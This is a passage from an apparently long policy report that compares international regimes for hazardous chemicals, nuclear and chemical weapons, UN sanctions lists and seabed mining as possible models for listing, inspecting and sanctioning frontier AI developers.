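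Russia and Kyrgyzstan told the 2025 conference that there was no evidence chrysotile was harmful, while Laos, Belarus and India cited its importance to their economies. Economic importance is not one of the treaty's criteria for listing, but under a consensus rule a government can block a listing for reasons the treaty doesn't recognise.

The veto has kept chrysotile off the treaty's list, but the treaty's bodies can still, in effect, warn governments about it. Since 2006 the conference has encouraged governments to use all available information when deciding on chrysotile imports, and the secretariat circulates what they report about the substance. Many governments have banned it under their own laws.

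### Why producers fight a listing that bans nothing

Exporters worry about how others will use the list. The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization treats any pesticide on it as highly hazardous, and a separate global framework aims to end the use of such pesticides in agriculture by 2035. Brazil complained in 2025 that private certification schemes were using the list to justify automatic bans. Argentina said this kept its farmers out of some markets.

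The evidence for these effects is disputed. In the Rotterdam Convention's (2025) draft report of its 2025 conference, one group of countries cites a study that found no conclusive evidence that listing affects pesticide prices or trade. Observers at the conference added that the main certifiers had already classed the disputed chemicals as hazardous. But governments do not need proof of a trade effect to vote against a listing. Campaigners think the asbestos industry also gains from the deadlock, since it can cite chrysotile's absence from the list as a sign that it is safe to use. An AI register could meet similar suspicion even if its founders described it as purely informational, particularly if insurers or government buyers started to consult it.

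Some countries that oppose a listing later accept it. Ethiopia and Kenya opposed listing fenthion in 2023 because they lacked cheap alternatives for killing quelea, small birds that devour grain crops. In 2025 both supported the listing and it passed, ten years after the conference had first agreed that the criteria were met. Allan and colleagues report that one observer wondered whether technical help with other ways of controlling the birds had prompted the change. The eight chemicals still waiting may be harder to list, since Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 28 April* (2025) found that almost all the countries blocking them were producers. Producers have more to lose from a listing than users, who may accept a substitute.

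### Attempts to remove the veto

Supporters of listing hazardous chemicals have tried twice to change the consensus rule. In 2016 twelve African governments proposed allowing a three-fourths vote when consensus failed. They withdrew the proposal in 2019, according to the Rotterdam Convention's *Proposed amendments*.

The second attempt, led by Switzerland, Australia and Mali (which later withdrew its sponsorship), would have bypassed the veto. It would have created a second list, Annex VIII, for chemicals that the experts had recommended but the conference had failed to list. According to a brochure from the Rotterdam Convention (2023), three-fourths of the treaty's parties would first have had to ratify the change. The parties that ratified could then have added chemicals to the new list by a three-fourths vote. Russia or Kazakhstan could have declined to ratify, and would then have had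 no duties under the change.

Even this proposal failed. According to the Rotterdam Convention's *Amendments*, adding a chemical to the existing list needs consensus, but three-fourths of the parties voting can amend the treaty itself. The sponsors relied on the second rule. China replied that the proposal was really a change to the existing list and therefore needed consensus. Russia forced two ballots on procedure and lost both. In the final vote on 12 May 2023, 92 of the 132 governments voting were in favour, seven short of the 99 required, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 1–12 May 2023* (2023).

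India pointed out that the 40 governments that won the vote represented more than half the world's population. This is a fair objection to one-state-one-vote systems, and China and India could raise it against almost any AI treaty. But it does less to justify letting a single small country such as Kyrgyzstan block everyone else.

In 2025, Kazakhstan proposed its own change, under which any item left unresolved after three ordinary meetings could be treated as concluded and dropped from the agenda. This would have let a producer end the discussion of chrysotile by waiting. Kazakhstan later withdrew the proposal.

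### The Stockholm vote on pentachlorophenol

The Stockholm Convention covers persistent organic pollutants, toxic chemicals that last for years in the environment and build up in living things. Listing a chemical has much heavier consequences than under the Rotterdam Convention, because parties must end production and use of any chemical in Annex A, apart from any exemptions they have agreed. Yet no single government can stop a listing, because Article 21(3) allows a three-fourths vote once efforts at consensus have failed.

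The parties first used that power in May 2015, to list pentachlorophenol, a pesticide and wood preservative. India had taken part in the expert committee that recommended the listing, but at the conference it rejected the committee's findings and repeatedly blocked agreement. Switzerland asked for a vote. EnviroNews Nigeria's *Triple Cops* reports 90 votes in favour, two against and eight abstentions, while The Guardian Nigeria's *Toxic pesticide globally banned after UN negotiations* reports 94 in favour. Both figures are far above the threshold. The Council of the European Union (2015) noted that the listing still allowed production and use for utility poles and their cross-arms.

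India lost the vote without becoming bound by the result. The convention offers two ways out:

- A party can notify the UN within a year of receiving formal notice of a new listing that it cannot accept it. If the party does nothing, the listing binds it.
- A party can declare when it joins that no new listing will bind it until it ratifies that particular listing. If it does nothing, it stays unbound.

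When India joined the Stockholm Convention in 2006, it declared that new chemical listings would bind it only if it ratified them. The 2015 vote in Geneva to list pentachlorophenol, which India opposed, therefore did not bind it. In 2020 its cabinet approved ratifying the listings of seven chemicals added after the original treaty. These included hexachlorobutadiene, which the 2015 conference had also listed, but not pentachlorophenol.

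The vote could still affect Indian companies through their customers. Parties that accept the listing may import pentachlorophenol only for disposal or for a permitted use, such as treating utility poles. They must also treat India as a non-party for this chemical, and may export it there only under extra conditions. The opt-out therefore protects production for the home market much better than exports.

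Chlorpyrifos, an insecticide, allows an unusually direct comparison of the Stockholm and Rotterdam rules because both sets of parties considered it in 2025. The Stockholm parties agreed to eliminate it. Within days, the Rotterdam parties failed to agree even to share information about trade in it, with Russia objecting that it did not meet the Rotterdam criteria. The threat of a vote probably helped the Stockholm parties agree, since a government that knows it can be outvoted has a reason to bargain. But their deal included a long list of temporary exemptions, many of which the expert committee had considered unnecessary, so concessions to objectors may also explain some of the agreement.

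### The Montreal Protocol's binding votes

The Montreal Protocol controls substances that destroy the ozone layer, especially chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which were once standard in refrigerators, aerosol cans and foam. A party that objects can neither veto nor opt out of a decision by the others to cut a controlled substance faster.

This power is in Article 2(9). A party must circulate its proposal six months before a meeting, and the parties must first seek consensus. If that fails, two-thirds of those voting can adopt the change, provided they include a majority of the developing countries voting and a majority of the other parties voting. The decision binds every party, normally six months after formal notice. A government that will not accept the decision has to leave the Protocol, which takes a year's notice.

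The parties have used these adjustments to cut consumption much faster than the original treaty required. The 1987 text required richer countries to halve their CFC consumption by the end of the 1990s. In 1990 the parties agreed to end that consumption by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the deadline up to 1996.

The parties made every adjustment by consensus, however, so nobody knows how a powerful producer would react to losing a vote. The power to adjust also covers only substances already under control. To add hydrofluorocarbons, a family of refrigerants that warm the climate, the parties had to negotiate the Kigali Amendment of 2016, which binds only the states that ratify it. Under an AI treaty built the same way, the parties could quickly tighten an agreed safety threshold, but they would have to ask each government again to accept limits on a new kind of system.

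### Did the trade ban bring countries in?

Article 4 of the Montreal Protocol restricts trade with countries that have not joined. Parties stopped importing CFCs from non-parties in 1990 and stopped exporting to them in 1993. They also banned imports from non-parties of products containing CFCs, such as refrigerators and car air conditioners. They considered extending the import ban to goods made with CFCs but not containing them, such as electronics cleaned with CFC solvents, but decided in 1993 that this was not feasible. A non-party could escape the ban by showing that it met the Protocol's limits, so the measure was aimed at conduct more than membership. No government brought a formal trade dispute against it.

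Twenty-four countries and the European Community signed the Protocol in September 1987, and today every UN member belongs to it. The economist Scott Barrett gives the trade ban much of the credit. Each country that joined closed another market to non-parties, so staying out became more expensive as membership grew. The ban also reassured governments that their CFC producers would not move to a non-party and export from there.

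South Korea and Taiwan fit this account well. South Korea at first expanded its CFC production, but it exported cars and appliances to countries inside the treaty, and it joined in 1992. Taiwan could not join because it is not a UN member, but it followed the limits anyway. It had no access to the treaty's fund for developing countries, so aid from the fund cannot explain why it complied.

India and China are better evidence that money mattered. Both stayed out of the Montreal Protocol at first, arguing that rich countries had caused most of the damage to the ozone layer. In 1990 the parties created the Multilateral Fund to pay developing countries' costs of switching to other chemicals. It started with $160 million for three years, with up to $80 million more if China and India joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. Both had large home markets, so a trade ban probably worried them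 less.

Substitutes made it easier to give up CFCs almost everywhere. DuPont, the American company that made about a quarter of the world's supply, announced in 1988 that it would stop producing them, and replacements turned out cheaper than many had feared. The economists James Murdoch and Todd Sandler found in 1997 that the cuts countries made in the late 1980s, before most of the Montreal Protocol's limits had taken effect, were consistent with voluntary action. On that view, the treaty mainly formalized cuts that governments were already willing to make.

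The substitutes, the fund and the trade ban all arrived within a few years of each other, so their separate effects are hard to measure. The ban seems to have mattered most for exporters that received no aid. There is little reason to think the ban would have worked as well if replacements for CFCs had been expensive. Developers who want to build a frontier AI model have no cheap substitute for it.

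### What an AI listing would have to name

Chrysotile is the same mineral in Kazakhstan as in Brazil. It has an international registry number, and a laboratory can identify it in a roof tile. An AI model is a large file of numbers that its owner can alter in an afternoon. The drafters of an AI listing would have to choose what to write in the entry, and each option has a weakness:

- The exact file. A cryptographic fingerprint identifies a model's file with near certainty, but changing a single number in it produces a different fingerprint.
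- The model and its descendants. Stockholm listings already do something similar, for example by covering perfluorooctanoic acid together with "its salts" and related compounds. Inspectors would need to prove that one model came from another, which is difficult if a company trained the second on the first one's answers.
- Any system above a capability or computing threshold. This would survive renaming and retraining, but someone would have to test the system or check how its developer trained it, and the host could refuse access.
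- The developer or the service. A company is easier to identify than a model, but the entry would also catch its harmless products. It would resemble the blacklists that governments keep of countries and airlines more than a register of substances.

The best entry would probably combine these, naming a developer's service and a defined capability, with fingerprints for models that anyone can download. Drafting it would take a long time. A similar problem arose at the Stockholm Convention's 2025 meeting over medium-chain chlorinated paraffins, a group of industrial chemicals used in plastics. The experts believed they had settled which of them to cover, but delegates reopened the question and argued into the second week, when many of their own specialists had gone home.

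Even when an entry is precise, the parties may not know which products contain the chemical. After the Stockholm parties agreed in 2023 to eliminate UV-328, a plastics additive, it was found in sealant tape and adhesives affecting nearly 4,000 aircraft. The airline industry had assured the experts that it was already switching to alternatives. The parties reopened the listing in 2025 and added an exemption, although each plane contained only eight or nine grams. A company can similarly build an AI model into other software, and the buyer may not know which model it contains.

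Cross-border controls are harder to apply to AI models than to chemicals. The Rotterdam Convention defines an export as the movement of a chemical from one party to another, and customs officers can check a shipment against its papers. When someone in Brazil uses a model running in a Virginia data centre, only the question and the answer cross the border. Brazil could act against payments, app stores or network access, but those powers usually belong to agencies other than customs. Remote access does help regulators in one way, because the developer can cut off a whole country at once. A model that people have already downloaded is much harder to control than a CFC, because each new tonne of CFCs needs a factory, while copying a model costs almost nothing. The specialised chips used to train frontier models are closer to the goods these treaties were written for, since they are physical,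 expensive and made by few companies.

Some proposed AI agreements would copy the Montreal Protocol by banning imports of AI from uncertified states. But the United States, home of the largest CFC producer, had joined the Protocol and pushed for it, so countries outside it stood to lose access to the biggest markets. If the United States and China stayed out of an AI treaty, its members would lose access to the leading models. Members could still hurt American developers by closing enough markets, but each would have a reason to reopen its own market to get those models back.

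## Nuclear and chemical weapons: inspections, referral and UN sanctions lists

The chemicals treaties rely mostly on importers and customs officers. The treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons go further by sending inspectors into the host state. A host that shuts them out can be referred to the UN Security Council, which can order every UN member to impose sanctions. People who want international limits on AI often start with these treaties. For example, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) draws on both inspection systems for a plan to halt the largest AI training runs.

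### What nuclear inspectors may ask for

Under the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970, the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China may keep their nuclear weapons because they had tested them before 1967. All other parties promise not to acquire any and must accept safeguards, which are checks by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) that no nuclear material has gone into weapons. The five nuclear powers accept safeguards only voluntarily, on terms they offer. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the treaty. They accept safeguards only on particular items, according to *IAEA Mechanisms to Ensure Compliance with NPT Safeguards* (2020), a study from the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR.

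A government first declares what nuclear material it has and where. Inspectors compare the declaration with plant records, samples and camera footage. If a discrepancy involves a "significant quantity", roughly enough material for one bomb, the IAEA treats it as a possible anomaly and its staff report it to the Director General. Refusing entry to inspectors also counts as an anomaly. The state then gets a chance to explain.

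For highly enriched uranium, a significant quantity is 25 kg of uranium-235. In June 2025 Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to as much as 60%, which contains up to about 265 kg of uranium-235, enough for ten bombs after further enrichment. AI has no measure this good. The closest is the amount of computation used in training, but Al Ramiah and colleagues accept that better algorithms would soon make any fixed limit outdated.

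The host state keeps some control over who inspects it. Under the IAEA's model agreement, the agency needs the state's consent to each inspector it assigns there. If the state rejects one, the agency proposes another, and only repeated refusals go to the IAEA's Board of Governors. In 2023 Iran withdrew its approval of several inspectors. The IAEA's Director General, Rafael Grossi, said they made up about a third of the agency's most experienced group in Iran.

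Routine inspections cover places that the state has declared. If the IAEA thinks it lacks the information it needs, it can request a special inspection elsewhere. The state is supposed to agree to the location, but the IAEA's Board of Governors can declare access "essential and urgent" and require it immediately, without waiting for arbitration. Inspectors still can't enter if the state physically blocks them.

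Since the 1990s the IAEA has also offered states a voluntary Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors access to more sites and information. UNIDIR looked at eight states whose safeguards breaches came before the Board and found that none had the protocol in force at the time. A voluntary inspection scheme for AI laboratories could easily miss violators in the same way.

### Who decides that a state has broken the rules

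The IAEA's 35-member Board of Governors can find by majority vote that a state is violating its safeguards agreement, and neither the host government nor a great power has a veto. The Board can then suspend technical aid, ask for the return of nuclear material and equipment, or report the state to the Security Council.

The texts don't make clear whether the Board has to make that report. Under the IAEA's statute it "shall" report non-compliance, while under the model safeguards agreement it "may". UNIDIR concludes that the Board has discretion in practice, and the Board has acted as if it does.

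Six of UNIDIR's eight cases ended in a finding of non-compliance, and VCDNP (2022), a research centre in Vienna, also counts six. The exceptions were South Korea and Egypt. South Korean scientists had secretly enriched a tiny amount of uranium, some of it to 77%. The IAEA's Board expressed serious concern in 2004 but took no further action. The small quantities and the government's cooperation may be reason enough, but South Korea's alliance with the United States probably also helped.

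### What the Security Council can order

An IAEA report does not oblige the Security Council to act. To use its binding powers under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, the Council must first find, under Article 39, a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression. It has interpreted "threat" broadly. In 2014 it applied the term to the Ebola epidemic in West Africa, so it could also apply the term to a dangerous AI system.

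After that finding, Article 41 lets the Council order measures short of armed force, such as cutting off trade, finance, transport or communications. Article 42 lets it authorise force. Every UN member has agreed under Article 25 to carry out the Council's decisions, and Article 103 puts that duty above obligations under any other treaty, including a trade agreement. A state that never joined the NPT is therefore still bound by these decisions, because it consented to them in general when it joined the UN.

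A binding decision requires nine of the Council's fifteen votes and no vote against from any of the five permanent members, the same five states that the NPT allows to have nuclear weapons. An abstention is not a veto. A permanent member can vote on Chapter VII measures against itself, so it can always block them.

Procedural decisions, such as whether to hold a meeting, need nine votes and cannot be vetoed. Russia and China tried to stop the Council from discussing Iran in March, June and July 2026, according to Security Council Report's *Iran* (2026), and lost by 11 votes to two each time. The United States or China could be outvoted in the same way over AI, which the Council has already held meetings on. Nine members could put an American laboratory on the agenda and question experts about it in public, but they could not restrict it.

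### How a company gets onto a UN sanctions list

Korea Mining Development Trading Corporation (KOMID), a state company in Pyongyang, was North Korea's main arms dealer. In October 2006, five days after North Korea's first nuclear test, the Security Council adopted Resolution 1718, which imposed sanctions and set up a committee of all fifteen Council members to name the companies and people to be sanctioned. The committee named none for two and a half years. After North Korea launched a long-range rocket in April 2009, the Council told the committee to start naming them, and later that month the committee listed KOMID, another trading company and a bank.

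A listing of this kind works as follows:

1. A government proposes the company and gives its reasons, often relying on intelligence that it will not fully share.
2. The other committee members have a few working days to object in writing. If nobody does, the company is on the list. Since the committee works by consensus, even an elected member can block a name, although it has no veto in the Council itself. The proposer can get round this by asking the whole Council to name the company in a resolution.
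3. Every UN member must freeze the company's money and property on its territory and stop anyone there from giving it more. Governments can allow exceptions, for example for basic expenses.
4. Each government does this under its own law. A German bank would freeze KOMID's account because an EU regulation requires it. The United States had already blocked KOMID's assets in 2005, four years before the UN acted.

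A company's home government has no vote at any of these stages unless it is on the Council. North Korea could not block KOMID's listing, but it could keep the company operating. UN investigators later found that KOMID had helped to build an arms factory in Namibia, whose government said in 2016 that it had ended its dealings with the firm. Another North Korean company, Green Pine, took over much of KOMID's business, and the committee did not list it until 2012.

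A listed AI developer could also resume work under a new name, since it could copy its models to a new company within hours. But it depends on suppliers and customers in many countries, so it would have far more to lose than an arms dealer used to working through front companies. If most governments enforced the listing, few frontier developers could operate as before.

To get off the list, KOMID would have to write to a UN office called the Focal Point for De-listing. The office passes the request to the government that proposed the listing and to the company's government, and then to the committee. Delisting also requires consensus, so the government that proposed the listing can block removal indefinitely.

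### The Kadi judgment

In October 2001 the UN's committee on al-Qaida and the Taliban listed Yassin Abdullah Kadi, a Saudi businessman, as a supporter of terrorism. The EU froze his assets under a regulation that copied the UN list. Nobody had shown him the evidence, and no UN court or tribunal could hear an appeal.

The European Court of Justice annulled the regulation as it applied to Kadi in September 2008. It held that the EU had violated Kadi's rights to a defence, to effective judicial review and to property. A foundation based in Sweden, Al Barakaat, won in the same judgment. The Court said it was reviewing only the EU's regulation, not the Security Council's decision. This was a fine distinction, because EU governments still had a duty under the UN Charter to freeze the money.

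The Court gave the EU three months to correct the problem. The European Commission sent Kadi a summary of the UN's reasons, considered his reply and kept the freeze. The EU's courts annulled that decision too. In its final ruling in July 2013, the Court of Justice found that the allegations were either too vague or unsupported by evidence. The UN committee had removed Kadi from its list the year before.

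By then the Council had created an ombudsperson to review requests from people on the al-Qaida list. Companies on the North Korea and Iran lists still have only the Focal Point. A frontier developer with money in Europe would almost certainly bring a case like Kadi's, and would have a good chance of winning if the evidence against it were a secret intelligence report or a safety test that it could not examine. Kadi's case took so long, though, that a similar win might come too late to save a company whose products are out of date within a year.

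### North Korea: a refused inspection and a weapons programme

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985 but did not let inspectors in until 1992. It said it had separated plutonium only once, about 90 grams. The IAEA's samples suggested it had done so several times. American satellite pictures showed two places at the Yongbyon nuclear complex that looked like hidden waste stores, and in February 1993 the IAEA's Director General, Hans Blix, asked for a special inspection of both. When North Korea refused, the IAEA's Board declared access essential and urgent and gave the country a month to comply.

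On 12 March North Korea announced that it was leaving the NPT. Any party may leave on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have put its supreme interests at risk. On 1 April the Board found North Korea in non-compliance and reported it to the Security Council. In May the Council asked North Korea to reconsider its withdrawal, and China abstained even on that request. North Korea suspended the withdrawal one day before it was due to take effect.

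The United States then negotiated directly with North Korea, which agreed in 1994 to freeze its plutonium production in return for fuel oil and the promise of two power reactors. The freeze lasted eight years, much longer than anything the Board or the Council had achieved, but the special inspection never took place. The deal collapsed in 2002 after American officials accused North Korea of having a secret uranium programme. North Korea expelled the inspectors and in January 2003 left the NPT on one day's notice, arguing that it had already served the rest of the notice period in 1993.

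The Board reported North Korea to the Council again in February 2003, and again no sanctions followed. The Council imposed them only after North Korea's nuclear test in October 2006, then tightened them repeatedly. By the end of 2017, it had banned North Korea's exports of coal, iron, seafood and textiles and limited its oil imports. China, which had voted for these measures, cut its purchases from North Korea by nearly 90% in 2018.

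That severely damaged the economy but did not stop the weapons programme. North Korea carried out six nuclear tests between 2006 and 2017, and in 2025 the Stockholm research institute SIPRI estimated that it had about 50 warheads. North Korea also found income that trade sanctions do not block. The FBI blamed North Korean hackers for the theft of about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from one exchange in February 2025.

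In March 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the panel of experts that reported on violations of the sanctions on North Korea. The National's *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring of Iran* (2026) notes that this ended 14 years of UN monitoring. Russia was by then getting weapons from North Korea for its war in Ukraine. It could end the panel because the panel's mandate needed renewing every year. The sanctions remain in force because they have no end date and the United States, Britain or France would have vetoed any attempt to lift them. Eleven governments, including the United States, Japan and South Korea, have since set up a monitoring team outside the UN.

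### Iran: from the first referral to the attacks of 2025

Iran joined the NPT in 1970, and in Article 1 of its safeguards agreement it accepted IAEA safeguards on all nuclear material in its peaceful activities. In 2002 an exile group exposed two undeclared nuclear sites in Iran. The IAEA's Board of Governors found Iran in non-compliance in September 2005 and reported it to the Security Council in February 2006, with Russia and China voting in favour. The Council ordered Iran to stop enriching uranium. When Iran refused, the Council imposed the first sanctions that December in Resolution 1737.

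In 2015 Iran agreed with six powers to cut its stock of enriched uranium and accept closer inspection in return for relief from sanctions. Sanctions had helped persuade Iran to negotiate, though much of the economic pressure came from American and European restrictions on oil and banking that went well beyond the UN's. That year the IAEA also completed its assessment of whether Iran had once worked on a nuclear weapon. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program* (2019), this was eight years after Iran agreed to a plan for answering the agency's questions.

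The United States left the 2015 Iran nuclear deal in 2018, and Iran began to exceed the deal's limits the following year. The IAEA was meanwhile asking about uranium traces at sites that Iran had never declared. On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's Board voted 19 to three to find Iran in non-compliance for failing to explain the traces.

Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear facilities the next day, and the United States struck three of them on 22 June. Neither country had the Security Council's authorisation. Israel must have planned its attacks long before the Board's vote, so the timing does not show that the vote caused them. But inspections almost entirely stopped within weeks of a finding that was meant to restore them. The IAEA withdrew its inspectors for their safety at the end of June, and on 2 July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation with the agency.

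Grossi replied that a state cannot suspend its safeguards agreement under any circumstances, according to an IAEA report that the Iranian news site Tabnak published as *متن گزارش «رافائل گروسی» به شورای حکام و شورای امنیت* (2026). The report also repeats Grossi's view that attacks on peaceful nuclear facilities violate the UN Charter. In September 2025, Grossi and Iran's foreign minister agreed in Cairo on a procedure for resuming inspections. On 20 November, Iran declared that the agreement was no longer in effect.

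### The sanctions that returned by themselves

The 2015 Iran nuclear deal included a mechanism called snapback to get around the Security Council veto. If one of the deal's participants complained that Iran was seriously breaking it, the Council had thirty days to vote on a resolution to keep the old sanctions lifted. If no resolution passed, the sanctions returned automatically. Russia could not protect Iran by vetoing the resolution, because that would help bring the sanctions back.

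Britain, France and Germany made the complaint against Iran on 28 August 2025. A resolution to continue sanctions relief got only four votes, and the earlier UN sanctions returned on the night of 27 to 28 September. According to Gulf News' *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts to keep monitoring* (2026), the sanctions include a freeze on Iranian assets abroad, a halt to arms deals and penalties for ballistic missile work.

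Russia and China both voted for the mechanism in 2015 but refuse to recognise the result. They argue that the three European governments had no standing to use it and that Resolution 2231, which contained the deal, expired on 18 October 2025. According to a United Nations transcript, a Russian diplomat told the Council that Resolution 1737 "long ago lost its force and relevance". Britain replied that six earlier resolutions are back in force. Most Council members agree with Britain, according to Security Council Report, and the mechanism seems to have worked as its drafters intended. But no court is likely to settle the dispute, so a listed Iranian company can have its accounts frozen in Paris while the Chinese authorities do not consider it listed.

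The quarrel has also damaged the Council's work on other countries. The National's *Iran sanctions dispute paralyses UN Security Council in record eight month deadlock* (2026) reports that members could not agree on who should chair the Iran committee, which held up the chairs of the Council's other committees. By August 2026 the deadlock had lasted a record eight months. Russia and China rejected all eight candidates for the panel of experts on Iran, and on 17 September they vetoed an extension of the mandate of the panel, which had never started work. France, which presided over the Council that month, said it would study other ways to enforce the sanctions. The Siasat Daily's *Russia, China veto UN bid to monitor Iran sanctions* (2026) suggests that one possibility is a monitoring team outside the UN, like the one for North Korea.

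### Iran in late 2026

A second war began on 28 February 2026 with American and Israeli strikes on Iran, and inspections stopped everywhere except at the Bushehr power plant. A ceasefire in June lasted about three weeks.

The Board put off reporting its 2025 finding to the Security Council three times, according to ABP Live's *Iran, The IAEA And The Security Council* (2026), before voting to report it on 9 September 2026 by 23 to three, with eight abstentions. This time Russia and China voted against. The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council* reports that Iran's mission complained that the Board had adopted the resolution "nonconsensually". The complaint has no legal weight, because the Board does not need consensus. Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group, a research organisation, was closer to right when he called the referral "an exercise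 in futility", since Russia and China could block any action that followed.

Iran's ambassador to the IAEA said that the bombing had made safe access to the damaged sites "materially impossible", according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). This is a serious argument for sites full of rubble and unexploded bombs, but a much weaker one for the others. Grossi told the Council on 27 October that Iran was also withholding information and access at facilities that had not been attacked, as reported in Anews' *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant IAEA access to verify* (2026).

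The IAEA reported on 13 November that it could not rule out that some of Iran's declared material had been diverted. The agency knew exactly how much uranium there was before the attacks, but now nobody outside Iran can account for it. This does not mean that Iran is building a bomb. Grossi suggested that Iran let inspectors back in stages. Israel National News' *Iran's enriched uranium raises alarm as Western powers demand inspections* (2026) reports that Iran, Russia and China answered the following week that full inspections would have to wait for an end to the attacks and credible guarantees against new ones. On 2 December Iran wrote to the UN Secretary-General to repeat that Resolution 2231 had expired and that the Council had no basis for discussing it.

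### Challenge inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, provides an inspection power that looks stronger than any the IAEA has. Any party can demand a challenge inspection of any place on another party's territory. The host may not refuse, and it gets as little as twelve hours' warning before a team from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) arrives.

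The OPCW's Executive Council, a body of 41 states, can stop a challenge inspection if it considers the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty. It must decide within twelve hours of receiving the request, and stopping the inspection takes three-quarters of all its members, or 31 votes. Neither the accuser nor the accused may vote, so even a powerful host would need the votes of 31 other states. Otherwise the inspection goes ahead, whereas the IAEA's Board needs a majority before it can insist on a special inspection.

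The host has more control once the team arrives. It can take up to 108 hours to let the inspectors into the site, and they then have 84 hours to work unless the host agrees to more. Under a procedure called managed access, the host may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment and log off computers, as long as it tries to address the inspectors' concerns in some other way. This is a reasonable compromise at a chemical plant, where traces of nerve agent stick to pipes and soil, but at an AI laboratory the host could log off the computers that the inspectors had come to examine. Some draft AI treaties still borrow the idea of challenge inspections.

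No government requested a challenge inspection in the Convention's first quarter-century, although the United States and others publicly accused several parties of cheating. Governments have good reasons to hold back. The accuser may have to reveal how it learned about the site. If the inspectors find nothing, perhaps because the host used those 108 hours to clean up, the accused government can say it has been cleared. It may also demand an inspection of the accuser's laboratories. Because nobody has used the power, the first request would look like a much graver accusation than the drafters intended.

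After a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people in August 2013, the United States threatened Syria with air strikes. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention within weeks, and it gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. But Syrian forces kept using chemical weapons. Russia and China vetoed UN sanctions over this in February 2017, and later that year Russia ended the joint investigation that had been naming those responsible.

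In 2018 the Convention's parties voted 82 to 24, over Russian and Syrian objections, to empower the OPCW to identify who had carried out a chemical attack. In 2021 they voted to suspend Syria's voting rights in the organisation. Neither decision forced Syria to comply, but they showed that a treaty body can keep investigating a party and flagging its violations when the Security Council is deadlocked.

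### Delay, cost and the states out of reach

The IAEA usually noticed that something was wrong fairly early. Most of the delay came afterwards, while governments argued over what to do.

| Case | Doubts begin | Non-compliance finding | Report to the Council | First UN sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North Korea | 1992 | April 1993 | April 1993 | October 2006 |
| Iran, first case | 2002 | September 2005 | February 2006 | December 2006 |
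| Iran, second case | 2018 | June 2025 | September 2026 | None from this report |

Even the fastest of these took more than four years. A bomb programme needs years of building and enrichment, so such a delay is dangerous but may still leave time to act. Frontier AI developers replace their best models every few months, so a body that took four years to decide would be ruling on a system no longer in use.

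The sanctions have caused hardship for the people living under them and have a poor record of changing a determined government's mind. They worked best on Iran between 2012 and 2015, when Russia, China and the Western powers were united and were offering a deal that Iran wanted. North Korea kept to its nuclear freeze in the 1990s while it was getting something in return. Neither success lasted, and the United States was the first to withdraw from the Iran deal.

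States that never joined the NPT have done better than those that joined and cheated. The Security Council asked Israel in 1981 to put its nuclear facilities under IAEA safeguards, and in 1998 it called on India and Pakistan to stop their weapons programmes. All three ignored the Council, which never imposed sanctions on them for doing so. In 2008 the main nuclear exporters, at America's urging, agreed to sell India civilian reactors and fuel. The Council had the legal power to act against all three states but lacked agreement among its five permanent members. A host government deciding whether to join an AI treaty would notice how little India lost by staying out of the NPT.

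The Security Council has never imposed sanctions on a permanent member, and the veto protects developers in Britain, France, the United States and China. A company in Canada or the United Arab Emirates has no such protection in law, but the Council could list it only if neither the United States nor China blocked the listing.

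## The seabed authority and a mining company seeking a licence from a non-member

The United States never joined the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea (UNCLOS), the 1982 treaty that created the International Seabed Authority (ISA). The ISA claims sole control over mining on the seabed beyond every country's jurisdiction. Since 2025 the American government has been considering applications from The Metals Company, a Canadian firm, to mine part of that seabed under American law. By early December 2026 the government had not issued a licence, but the ISA had done little to slow it down.

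### How the ISA licenses companies

The Metals Company wants to mine polymetallic nodules, lumps of rock containing nickel, copper, cobalt and manganese. They lie on the floor of the Clarion-Clipperton Zone, a stretch of the Pacific between Hawaii and Mexico. UNCLOS makes the international seabed and its minerals the common heritage of humankind. Under Article 137, no state or company may acquire rights to those minerals outside the treaty's rules, and nobody may recognise rights acquired that way.

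A company that wants to explore needs a member state to sponsor it and a contract with the ISA. The treaty's duties apply to the company partly through the sponsor, which must regulate the company under national law. The Metals Company has two subsidiaries with such contracts. Nauru sponsors Nauru Ocean Resources Inc. (NORI) and Tonga sponsors Tonga Offshore Mining Limited (TOML). Mondaq's *Deepsea Mining Companies Bring Landmark Claims Against The International Seabed Authority* puts each contract area at about 75,000 square kilometres.

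A Council of 36 member states supervises the contractors, with advice from a Legal and Technical Commission of 41 experts. An Assembly of all 172 members, including the EU, sets general policy.

The ISA's contracts cover only exploration. The ISA has been writing rules for commercial mining since 2014 and has regularly missed its deadlines, as Mongabay's *UN regulator delays deep-sea mining rules but extends criticized exploration contract* (2026) reports. In 2021, Nauru invoked a treaty clause that gave the ISA two years to finish the rules, but it did not finish in time. Forty-six countries now support a moratorium or a pause. A company that wants to start mining therefore can't currently get the ISA's permission, however good its application.

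### The American mining law

The US Deep Seabed Hard Mineral Resources Act of 1980 lets the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) license American citizens and companies to mine the international seabed. Congress meant the Act as a stopgap while governments negotiated UNCLOS, according to Legal 500's *Analyzing The Legal Landscape Since Trump’s 2025 Deep Sea Mining Executive Order* (2026). But President Reagan refused to sign the treaty, largely because of its seabed rules. The Senate has never approved it, even though a 1994 agreement rewrote much of its mining section to meet American objections.

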